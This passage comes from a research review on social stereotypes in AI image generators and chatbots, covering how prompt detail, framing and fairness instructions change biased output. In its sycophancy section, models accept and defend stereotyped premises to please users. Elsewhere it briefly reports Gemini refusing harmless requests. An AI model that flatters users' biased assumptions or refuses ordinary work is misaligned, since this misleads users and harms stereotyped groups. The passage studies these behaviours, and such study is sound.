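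This is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim, because these users supplied the detail that should have prevented the stereotype. However, the researchers chose striking examples, so their results show that such failures happen but not how often. The *IMPLICIT-Bench* figures for Qwen-Image suggest that these failures remain common for strongly stereotyped prompts in at least one newer generator.

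### Filling the gaps before the generator does

Developers can respond to an underspecified prompt by changing it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would show a more varied range of people when a prompt described someone, such as a firefighter, without stating their race or gender. One way the system did this was apparently by adding words to users' prompts. Users soon found that when they asked for a person holding a sign, the sign sometimes displayed words they had not typed, such as "black" or "female".

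The change helped where OpenAI had presumably looked for problems. When Bianchi and colleagues tried DALL·E, its images of people in various occupations had a range of skin tones and included both men and women. Other stereotypes remained. DALL·E drew a blonde woman leading a meeting when asked to, but when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew her listening to someone else.

In 2023, OpenAI put ChatGPT between the user and its new image generator, DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands the user's request into a longer description, so a six-word request may reach the generator as a whole paragraph. The people DALL·E draws by default also changed. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 2 had acknowledged that the prompt "lawyer" mostly produced white-looking men. For DALL·E 3, the company reported that people in the images tended to look white, female and young.

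Adding variety can make images inaccurate. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for historical pictures received images of Second World War German soldiers and American founding fathers as people of colour. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Google began to restore images of people that August. It did not explain exactly how the tuning worked, so the tuning may have involved more than rewriting prompts.

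A prompt can constrain a detail without stating it. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, but the date and the army make some answers wrong. A request for a firefighter leaves race open. Software that adds racial variety whenever a prompt doesn't mention race will treat both requests the same way.

Prompt rewriting has since become a common part of image generation. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the chat model revises prompts automatically, and developers can retrieve the revised version. Google's documentation for its Imagen models describes a similar rewriter, which is on unless the developer turns it off. Both companies present rewriting mainly as a way to get better pictures.

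### ChatGPT's prompts and DALL·E's librarians

Because ChatGPT lets users see the rewritten prompt, an auditor can compare it with both the original request and the picture. Spennemann (2025), in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, did this for librarians and curators. Each request named a type of library or museum and asked ChatGPT-4o for an image of "a typical librarian" or "a typical curator" inside it. ChatGPT wrote a detailed prompt, and DALL·E generated an image from it. Spennemann saved both and deleted the chat before starting again. He then compared what ChatGPT had specified with the apparent gender of the person in each of 680 images.

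| Gender information in ChatGPT's prompt | Women drawn | Men drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 37 | 3 |
| Male | 2 | 37 |
| Male or female | 24 | 28 |
| A blazer | 5 | 99 |
| A tailored suit | 0 | 7 |
| Clothing for either gender, such as a cardigan | 15 | 11 |
| None | 104 | 308 |

When ChatGPT's prompt specified one gender, DALL·E followed it in 74 of 79 images, or 94 percent. When the prompt didn't specify gender, DALL·E drew a man in 308 of 412 images, or about 75 percent. (The article's text gives 84.9 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Most of the skew therefore arose when DALL·E drew images from prompts that left gender unspecified.

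ChatGPT's choice of clothes also contributed. Of the 104 people whose prompt mentioned a blazer, 99 were men, which is odds of about 20 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for prompts that had no gender information. The probability account predicts this increase for a detail that the model associates with men. Spennemann also found blazers in 28.5 percent of the prompts for a separate set of 200 images of women in cultural occupations, so ChatGPT doesn't use the word only for men. Because ChatGPT chose when to mention a blazer, something else in those prompts may have contributed to the increase, but the extra detail didn't weaken the default toward men.

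Spennemann also reran one prompt that offered DALL·E "a tailored suit or a chic dress", and it drew mostly men. In ten attempts, it drew eight men, one woman and one mixed pair. When the prompt mentioned the dress first, it drew seven men, one woman, one mixed pair and one pair of men.

These images don't resemble the workforce. Spennemann estimates that about 70 percent of librarians and curators in English-speaking countries are women. The images also don't match the popular stereotype of a librarian, an older white woman. DALL·E seems to have defaulted to a male professional here, regardless of what people associate with the job.

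Stating a person's gender in the prompt reliably determined the gender DALL·E drew, but stating an age was less effective. When ChatGPT's prompt described someone as middle-aged, DALL·E drew them as young or old about a third of the time. When the prompt gave no age, it drew 59.3 percent of people as young. Only seven of the 680 people appeared to be anything other than white, but none of ChatGPT's prompts mentioned ethnicity, so the audit doesn't show whether stating it would have worked.

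The word "typical" in the original requests is an instruction to show the most representative librarian, which could reduce variety in the output of ChatGPT or DALL·E, although Spennemann describes the requests as unconstrained. The audit did not include the same request without the word. It also can't separate missing information from the choice of clothes at the first stage, because every user request followed the same pattern.

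Spennemann recommends that users state the gender, age and ethnicity they want, and that developers offer a male and a female version side by side. According to his table, stating the gender will usually work. But then the user makes the choice instead of the model, and this doesn't show that adding other details, such as a librarian's specialism, would make the model's choices less stereotyped. ChatGPT's prompts already described the rooms and clothes in detail, and three quarters of those that left gender open still produced men.

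### One added word

A more recent audit shows that adding one word to a prompt can reverse a default. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and methods. In March and April 2025, they asked DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for colour portrait photographs of "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person", collecting 64 images per prompt from each platform.

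| Platform | "Person": women | "Warm person": women | "Competent person": women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Midjourney | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% |

The researchers predicted that "a person" would produce more men than women, but it produced more women. They suggest that developers' attempts to reduce bias may have caused this, and cite OpenAI's measures as an example. That explanation fits their results poorly, since OpenAI's DALL·E was the only platform close to an even split. The other companies may have made similar changes, but the study provides no direct evidence that they did.

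Adding "competent" to the prompt multiplied the odds of getting a man by nine. On Stable Diffusion, the share of images showing women fell from seven in eight to none. The longer prompt produced the more stereotyped result, which is a clear exception to the claim that adding information about a person reduces stereotyping. The exception is narrow because competence is itself part of the stereotype about men. The experiment didn't test a neutral fact such as the person's home town, and adding "warm", which is part of the stereotype about women, had almost no effect.

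Weinmann and colleagues then specified gender in the prompts, generating 384 images of "a man" and 384 of "a woman". Women tilted their heads more on average (7.7 degrees, compared with 5.6 for men), and their faces took up less of the picture. DALL·E and Stable Diffusion made nearly everyone smile, but gave women broader smiles. Midjourney made almost nobody smile. The prompts specified gender but not expression, pose or framing, and the models introduced further gender differences in those.

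### What a richer prompt might have changed

Audits can establish a model's defaults for particular prompts at a particular time, but not that a user who wrote more would have received something better. That would require a comparison with more detailed prompts, which the largest audits didn't make. *TALES* (2025), an audit of how generated stories portray different cultures, used prompts that gave only a topic and a cultural identity. It acknowledges that more specific prompts might change the proportion of misrepresentations.

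Models misrepresented cultures in their stories even though they had the relevant cultural knowledge. It is worth comparing short prompts with more detailed ones, because more detail about the setting might lead a model to use that knowledge or might equally give it more material to exoticise.

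## Experiments that vary how much information the prompt gives

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest test of whether missing information brings out stereotypes. Unlike stories, they have a correct answer to check against, and researchers can control exactly how much information the text includes.

### Questions the text can and cannot answer

Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, gave five language models short passages about two people and asked questions that the passages didn't answer. In one example, the only information was that Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question was "Who was a hunter?" Nothing in the passage favours either person, so a consistent preference over many such questions points to a stereotype.

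A single answer is a poor guide, however. One model gave Jennifer a score of 0.73 and Gerald 0.26. When the passage mentioned Jennifer first, Gerald came out ahead by 0.54 to 0.45, so the first result partly reflected a preference for whoever came second. Li and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over both orders. They also asked who could never be a hunter and subtracted those scores, because a model that ignores what the question asks would favour the same person both times:

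bias toward a person = average score for "was a hunter" − average score for "can never be a hunter"

This gives 0.40 − 0.235, or about 0.17, for Gerald and 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15, for Jennifer. The model associated hunting with the man, although its first answer suggested the opposite.

All five models showed stereotypes about gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion, and larger models often showed stronger ones. But none of the passages contained the answer, so the experiment couldn't show how adding information would have changed the results.

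*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) added that comparison. Its benchmark has 58,492 questions on nine kinds of social bias in the United States, and each scene comes in a short and a long version. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The short version ends there, while the long version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. The model is then asked who is bad at maths and must choose the girl, the boy or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" for the short version and the girl for the long one. Other versions swap the children's roles or ask who is good at maths, so a model can't do well by always naming the girl.

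The bias score uses only the answers that name one of the two people:

long version: bias = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

short version: bias = (1 − accuracy) × the same quantity

Suppose a model answers 100 short-version questions. It correctly says "unknown" 60 times and names a child 40 times, and 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype. The first formula gives 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.4 gives a bias score of 0.2, or 20 percent. A score of 0 means no consistent lean, and 100 percent means every answer follows the stereotype.

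Parrish and colleagues tested versions of UnifiedQA, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, all strong question-answering models at the time. None answered more than 67.5 percent of the short versions correctly, and between 56 and 77 percent of their errors fitted the stereotype. With the long versions, the models were much more accurate and their bias scores moved closer to zero. However, overall accuracy was still up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it, and for questions about gender the gap exceeded 5 points in most models.

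This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, but the long version of a BBQ question contains the answer. Other context seems to have had little effect. When the researchers removed the scene and gave UnifiedQA only the question, its accuracy and bias were about the same as with the short version. The sentence that settled the question accounted for the difference between the short and long versions, and users who ask for a story or a letter rarely supply information that decisive.

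These models predate ChatGPT, so their scores don't describe current chatbots. The short-version score also becomes less informative as models get better at choosing "unknown". At 99 percent accuracy, the score can't exceed 1 percent, even if every remaining error follows a stereotype. A chatbot could reach that accuracy and still make every nurse in its stories a woman, because a request for a story offers no "unknown" option.

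Some newer evidence comes from other languages. *PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Persian benchmark of the same design, with 37,742 questions based on stereotypes that Persian speakers recognised. Farsi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, and found bias in 12 of 16 topics overall. Models adapted for Persian were generally more biased than the others. The paper also cites a Basque version in which larger models did better when the text contained the answer but showed more bias when it didn't.

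Extra detail that doesn't settle a question may even make matters worse, as the drop in abstentions in *Breaking the Benchmark* suggests.

### Letters with and without a biography

Wan and colleagues studied reference letters, which are closer to what people ask chatbots to write. They first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. The odds of words of agency ("agentic" words) appearing were 1.18 times as high in men's letters as in women's, and the odds of words of communion ("communal" words) were 0.91 times as high.

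In the main experiment, the prompts included biographies adapted from Wikipedia. Each biography appeared once with a man's name and pronouns and once with a woman's, so the two candidates had the same career. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters, and Alpaca, an open model, produced 4,228. A program labelled each sentence as agentic or communal.

Letters for men still contained a larger share of agentic sentences than letters for women, with a t-statistic of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. The values are large partly because there were many letters, since a t-statistic grows with sample size. If about half the letters were for each gender, both values correspond to a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That gap is modest, with a lot of overlap, but the candidates had identical careers. Given the same biography for both, ChatGPT called the woman "great to work with" and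 the man "a standout in the industry".

The experiment can't show whether the biography made the gap smaller. Wan and colleagues counted words in the letters without biographies and classified sentences in the letters with them, so the two results are on different scales. The gap in the letters with biographies is still evidence against the strong form of the claim.

Wan and colleagues also examined the sentences in the letters that the biographies did not support. If stereotypes enter where the model has to invent details, those sentences should be more gendered than the rest. In women's letters, the invented sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole, which the researchers interpret as the model amplifying its bias.

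The results for men cast doubt on that interpretation. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether the invented sentences in men's letters were more agentic than the whole letter. The p-value was 1.00, which means the difference almost certainly ran the other way. Invented sentences were therefore probably less agentic for both genders. To find out whether invention makes a letter more gendered, the researchers would have to compare the gap between men and women in the invented sentences with the gap in the supported ones.

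### Personas with more and fewer labels

Researchers also ask chatbots to speak as a persona, a fictional character from a particular group. To measure stereotyping, many use a method from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023). It identifies "marked words", which appear significantly more often in text about one group than in text about a reference group, usually white people or men. A long list of marked words means that the model describes the group as different, though not every marked word is a stereotype.

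*A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), by Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues at Penn State, is the most direct test of added information. The researchers collected answers from 126 people in the United States to six questions, such as "Please describe yourself." They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as personas matched to those people. Each prompt gave one of four amounts of demographic information, and the fullest included race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

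One of the paper's measures, which it calls novelty, compares how much answers vary within a racial group with how much they vary across everyone. A high score means that some groups' answers are unusually alike, and the paper treats the score as a sign of how differently the model portrays the groups. Another measure captures how much the answers vary in meaning.

| Information in the prompt | Difference between groups | Variety of answers |
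|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.453 | 1.621 |
| Race and age | 0.388 | 1.648 |
| Race, age and gender | 0.337 | 1.691 |
| Full profile | 0.314 | 1.713 |
| Real people's own answers | 0.105 | 1.910 |

Each step that added information to the prompt lowered the models' score for group differences. With race alone, the score was 0.348 above that of real people. With the full profile it was 0.209 above, so the extra details removed about 40 percent of the excess. The last step added occupation, nationality and relationship status together but lowered the score least, by 0.023, compared with 0.065 for age.

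Some of this improvement may come from the experiment's design. When a prompt gives only race, every Black persona has the same description. Full profiles differ from person to person, so the answers would vary more even if the model relied on race just as much.

The models' vocabulary supports this more cautious reading. Even with full profiles, they kept using words such as "heritage" and "resilience" for personas from minority groups, while real people in every group wrote more about work, family and everyday life. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that talked about gospel music, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these topics, but rarely all of them.

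The portrayals were also flattering. One sentiment-analysis program gave the Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants' own answers. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared only ten AI-written personas with ten human-written ones, and it also found the AI-written ones more positive and more stereotypical.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues added only categories that many people share to their prompts. None of the prompts included individuating information, such as what the woman did last weekend or why she chose her job, so the experiment is better evidence about adding labels than about describing a person.

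Giving the persona a more specific topic might help in a different way. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang measured caricature, where a persona's answers exaggerate what sets its group apart. GPT-4 was especially prone to it when simulating political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A persona asked about a particular local bus route has less reason to talk about heritage than one asked to describe herself.

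### The same identity in nine wordings

A prompt can also present the same information in different ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine prompt types on five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They gave the persona's identity as a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), as a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'") or through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They combined each of these with three formats, which told the model it was this person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented the details as interview answers.

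Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions from all five models. The researchers had first removed identity labels that the models repeated from the prompt, so the improvement didn't come simply from leaving out the word "Hispanic". Both approaches also made the counts more similar across groups.

One of the clearest differences was in the language of the replies. Although all the prompts were in English, 98.8 percent of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were in another language when the researchers used a plain label to ask it to think of a Hispanic person. The figure was zero when they used a title and surname, and also when they used the interview format, even if it stated the person's ethnicity outright.

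The interview prompts were longer than the plain ones but gave the model no more facts about the person, so their advantage must come from the format. Perhaps "You are a Hispanic woman" makes ethnicity seem like the point of the task, while an interview presents it as one answer among several. Lutz and colleagues suggest something similar about labels in general, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

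Names may also reduce stereotyping partly because models don't always associate them with the intended group. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes treated surnames associated with Black Americans as French, describing a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris, for example. Such errors would reduce stereotypes about Black Americans without improving how the models portray them.

A second test in the study gives some reason to prefer the interview format. The researchers compared the models' answers to opinion questions with those of real survey respondents from the same groups. For OLMo-2-7B, the model whose answers were closest to the respondents', the interview format reduced the average distance between the two sets of answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used plain labels. With surnames, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats.

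In BBQ, by contrast, UnifiedQA and the larger version of DeBERTaV3 relied on gender stereotypes more when choosing between first names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man". Those models were older and had to choose between two people, whereas Lutz and colleagues asked for self-descriptions and used surnames. Replacing a label with a name therefore does not reliably reduce stereotyping across tasks.

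### Company details that opened a gap in hiring

In hiring, adding context to a prompt can create a race or gender gap that was absent with a simpler prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names or other details that signalled race or gender. The simple version of the prompt described little beyond the screening task and the candidate. The realistic version added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Both versions included an instruction not to discriminate.

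With the simple prompts, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. After the researchers added details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were required to answer with only yes or no.

The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men. The models treated candidates differently because of their group, but in the opposite direction to the usual stereotypes about competence. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but when they removed it, the gaps were of a similar size. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with other employers, including General Motors.

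Both prompts gave the models detailed information about each candidate. The prompts differed in their description of the employer, which had no bearing on whether one of two identical candidates was better. On the simple probability account, this difference should not have affected the gap. The realistic prompt may have more closely resembled situations in which the models had learned to take race and gender into account, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

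The effect was also hard to predict from the prompt. When the researchers asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when they added that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because the newer version rejected nearly everyone.) The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

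Adding facts about the candidate could also signal race. When the researchers removed names but added membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks largely removed the gaps in the open models by changing the models' internal calculations. They found the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from white and male from female candidates, then set each to a neutral midpoint. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. Someone typing a request into a chatbot can't make this change, although a company that runs an open model can.

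### Gossip, dates and audiences

The largest test of how context affects stereotypes, *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), again uses multiple-choice items. It takes existing items, each offering a stereotypical completion, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. It keeps these options but changes the situation in the prompt: the country, the year, whether the remark was gossip or a direct statement, and whether the implied observer was similar or dissimilar. The model must choose the option that "most people would consider typical".

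In the most detailed version of the test, six models answered 50 items in 360 contexts. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often each model chose the stereotype. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Gossip compared with direct statement | Dissimilar observer compared with similar | 1990 compared with 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | +4.0* | +1.8 | +3.2 |
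| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.1* | +0.1 | +5.1* |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +3.1* | +13.3* | +6.4* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +7.0* | +3.0 | +9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.0 | +11.7* | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.8* | +3.2* | +4.9* |

Gossip raised stereotype choices significantly in five of the six models. The observer affected DeepSeek's and Grok's choices a great deal and Claude's hardly at all. Claude also chose the stereotype most often overall, about 80 percent of the time, so its steadiness may not be an advantage for a company that serves many kinds of customers.

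The question is about what other people would find typical, so a model could choose more stereotypes for 1990 because it correctly judges that people held them more widely then. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes. The result still matters to someone who mentions a period or an audience in passing without expecting this to change how the model describes people.

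The gossip result also compares one detailed prompt with another, so it doesn't test whether detailed prompts produce more stereotypes than bare ones. A second part of the study, covering 4,229 items, is more relevant because it included the original versions without added context. In three open models for which the paper reports this comparison, added context lowered stereotype choices by 2.2 to 7.9 points. Gossip also worked differently in this part, tending to lower stereotype choices in the Llama and Mistral models by up to 2.6 points while still raising them in some others.

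Even the comparison with bare prompts gives the claim only limited support. With added context, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B chose the stereotype between 34 and 37 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three options. The longer prompts may simply have made these small models' answers more random. Llama 3.3 70B provides better evidence, since it stayed well above chance and still chose the stereotype 2.2 percentage points less often on one type of item and 6.1 points less often on the other.

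### Five levels of detail

Most of these experiments compare only two prompts, so they can't show whether each added detail continues to help. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, used five levels of information. They wrote 220 scenario templates with the help of psychologists, filled in the details in different ways, and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models.

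The study measures cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), not social stereotypes, but two of its eight biases resemble stereotyping. Overattribution means explaining someone's behaviour by their character when circumstances might explain it. Representativeness bias means judging what is likely by what fits an expectation, such as deciding from two people's clothes which one is the therapist. The scores below are the share of answers that avoided the bias, averaged over the models.

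| Level | Main addition to the prompt | All eight biases | Overattribution | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal description of the task | 0.610 | 0.667 | 0.442 |
| 2 | Basic context and a clear request | 0.632 | 0.585 | 0.396 |
| 3 | A list of steps to follow | 0.644 | 0.523 | 0.502 |
| 4 | A description of a good answer | 0.655 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| 5 | True background information | 0.655 | 0.539 | 0.485 |

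On average, models resisted bias slightly better as the prompts became more detailed. But on the two biases closest to stereotyping, they did worse at level 2, where the prompts mainly added context. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra context drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario. Models did worst on overattribution at level 3, scoring 14 points lower than at level 1.

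Resistance to representativeness bias improved at levels 3 and 4, but this may be because those prompts often also told the model to be objective, accurate or fair. The background information at level 5 did not improve the score further, and the average over all eight biases stayed the same.

The basic design would work well for studying stereotypes if researchers separated facts from instructions. A test of reference letters could begin with a name, then add the purpose of the letter, the candidate's record and finally a supervisor's comments on specific work. The researchers would compare Kelly's letters with Joseph's at every level, with and without a request for fairness. They would also use the same measure throughout, which Wan and colleagues did not do.

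### Which information helps, and for which tasks

The type of information in the prompt matters more than the amount. Including a fact that settles the question clearly reduces stereotyping, but details about the surroundings have mixed effects and can make a model's answers depend more on a person's group.

| Information added or changed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that answers the question | Multiple-choice questions | Much less stereotyping, with a small gap left |
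| A biography | Reference letters | A gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation remained |
| Age, gender, occupation and similar labels | Personas | Smaller differences between groups, but still about three times those among real people |
| An interview format instead of a direct instruction | Personas | Fewer marked words |
| A description of the employer | Hiring decisions | New gaps of up to 11 points, favouring Black and female candidates |
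| Gossip or an earlier date | Judging what is typical | More stereotype choices in most of the newer models |

Adding information to the prompt helps with factual questions if the user knows the relevant fact. For personas, a fuller demographic profile helps somewhat, but the way the prompt introduces the person's identity also matters. A screening prompt that seemed fair in a simple test may not remain fair once an employer adds the company's own details. A professor who gives a chatbot Kelly's full record will probably get a more accurate letter, but should still check whether it describes her achievements or mainly how pleasant she was to work with.

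## Experiments that vary framing, instructions and cues to identity

Two prompts can give a chatbot the same facts and still get different answers. A professor could ask, "How did Kelly do as a team leader?" or "Why was Kelly too emotional to lead the team?" Neither question gives details of her work, but the second is loaded because it assumes she was too emotional to lead. The professor could also ask the chatbot to be fair, or write either question in another dialect, without telling it anything more about Kelly.

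### Questions that assume a stereotype

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to align with the views a user states or implies. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues ran an early test in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024). They adapted 333 opinions from tweets about climate change, feminism, abortion and atheism, and sent them to five models, including ChatGPT 3.5. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. Godel, an older chatbot, accepted a claim that feminists are unstable, while ChatGPT objected to a blanket claim that religious people don't acknowledge scientific discoveries.

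A model that agrees with a user that climate change is a serious threat may be giving the answer it would give anyone, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. Later tests separate sycophancy from the model's own view by changing the user's view while keeping the issue fixed. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the simulated user is neutral, agrees or disagrees. A verdict that stays the same reflects the model's own leaning, while one that follows the user is sycophantic. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner, and presents each position once as the user's and once as the other person's.

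Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with stereotypes in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They took 200 strongly worded stereotypes from StereoSet, an established collection of test sentences, and had GPT-4o turn each into a question that assumed the stereotype without stating it. Four more messages then defended the assumption. GPT-4o judged whether each of the tested model's five replies challenged it.

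The score is the average number of replies before a model's first failure, ranging from 0 if it fails at once to 5 if it never fails. Hong and colleagues ran the test with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant and again with an instruction to avoid sycophancy.

| Model | Standard instruction | Instruction against sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 2.97 |
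| o3-mini | 2.31 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.72 | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.73 | 3.88 |

Most, but not all, of these failures came after the user had pressed the point. Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.72 means that it failed in its first reply to at least 28 percent of the questions. GPT-4o could withstand pressure in other settings. When its instructions assigned it a side in a debate, it held that side for an average of 4.67 replies.

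In five of the six pairs that allow a comparison, the chat-trained version gave way sooner than the base model. The exception was Gemma 2, whose score rose from 1.17 to 2.36 with chat training, so the effect depends on how a developer does the training. All 17 models tested predate 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's chatbots answer the same questions.

The right-hand column shows that a single standing instruction more than doubled GPT-4o's score. This matters for responsibility because people who take a stereotype for granted are unlikely to add a request to challenge it, but developers and deployers can put that instruction in the system prompt for everyone.

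A task can also invite stereotypes without naming a group, by requiring that some group fill a negative role. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) gave models debate-style tasks in which they assigned groups to modern and stereotyped roles. On terrorism, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role more than 80 percent of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. In English, GPT-4o associated Africans with backwardness in 58.4 percent of cases, compared with a baseline of 20 percent. The models almost never gave Western groups the stereotyped role. The struggling student in the stories of Shieh and colleagues was a similar role.

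Other evidence is less direct. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used a panel of AI judges to rate replies from the model Mistral. The judges generally found more bias when the prompts invited agreement than when they were neutral, but one found almost no bias under any condition, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Models also differ widely in how often they reject false assumptions in questions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model did so 84 percent of the time, a Llama model 50 percent and a Mistral model 2 percent.

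These results may understate what people encounter in everyday use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test models through the programming interface, while companies commonly tune their consumer apps for warmth and rapport. It counts accepting the user's framing as a form of sycophancy, even if the model never says the user is correct.

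A user who asks why Kelly was too emotional to lead contributes to the answer in a way that a user who asks for a bedtime story does not. How much the user's intent should count is a moral question. But the user's wording doesn't fully determine the answer, since models differed nearly fourfold on the same 200 questions.

### Asking the chatbot to be fair

In *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli (2025) tested whether a request for fairness could suppress stereotypes, using 100 StereoSet sentences about race or nationality. They asked three small open models for eight words to fill a gap in each sentence, with and without a request to make the words inoffensive and free from stereotypes. Three people then rated each pair of lists without knowing which prompt had produced which list.

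| Model | Lists with stereotypes, no request | Lists with stereotypes, fairness request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31% | 31% |

With only 100 sentences, Llama's drop of 9 points could be due to chance. The raters' direct comparisons are better evidence that the request helped. They judged Llama's ordinary list more stereotyped in 26 cases and its "fair" list more stereotyped in 9. For OLMo the split was 16 to 12, which is no evidence of an effect. With the request, all three models also produced fewer lists with words that didn't fit the sentence.

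Language models process text through a series of layers. Cassese and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which word each model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. For each gap, they compared the probabilities of a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated word from StereoSet. In Gemma's last layer, the fairness request reduced the stereotypical word's share from 62.5 to 51.4 percent and raised the anti-stereotypical word's from 32.7 to 42.2 percent. One layer earlier, it reduced the stereotypical word's share only from 82.5 to 81.7 percent. The stereotypical word stayed ahead in the last layer of all three models.

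Cassese and colleagues conclude that such requests don't change a model's underlying preference for stereotypes. The evidence for this is limited because none of the three words was ever among the model's most likely choices, so a change in their order would have had little effect on what the model wrote. The internal measure is also a weak guide to the output, because OLMo's lists did not improve even though its internal probabilities shifted about as much as Llama's.

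A model may follow a fairness request without recognising the stereotype it avoids. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) found that small models could correct their answers when asked to be unbiased, but didn't reliably identify the bias when asked about it. Asking a chatbot whether its letter about Kelly is stereotyped therefore tests a different ability from asking it to write a fair letter, and may be less useful.

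Broader instructions can also affect output. In *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025), models chose between a more and a less stereotypical sentence. When the prompt asked for the answer of a "bad" person, two models consistently chose the more stereotypical one. These models had evidently learned which sentence people would disapprove of, and the instruction determined how they applied what they had learned.

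### When the same instruction helps one model and not another

The dialect experiment in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* also tested whether instructions could change how models judged the writers of 15 matched sentence pairs. One instruction told the model to act as an unbiased linguistic analyst. Another asked it to reason step by step about whether it was reacting to what the person said or how they said it. In a third setup, one copy of the model wrote an answer, a second criticised it and a third revised it. An AI judge scored the bias in every answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score for African American English minus the average for Standard American English.

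| Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Step by step | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

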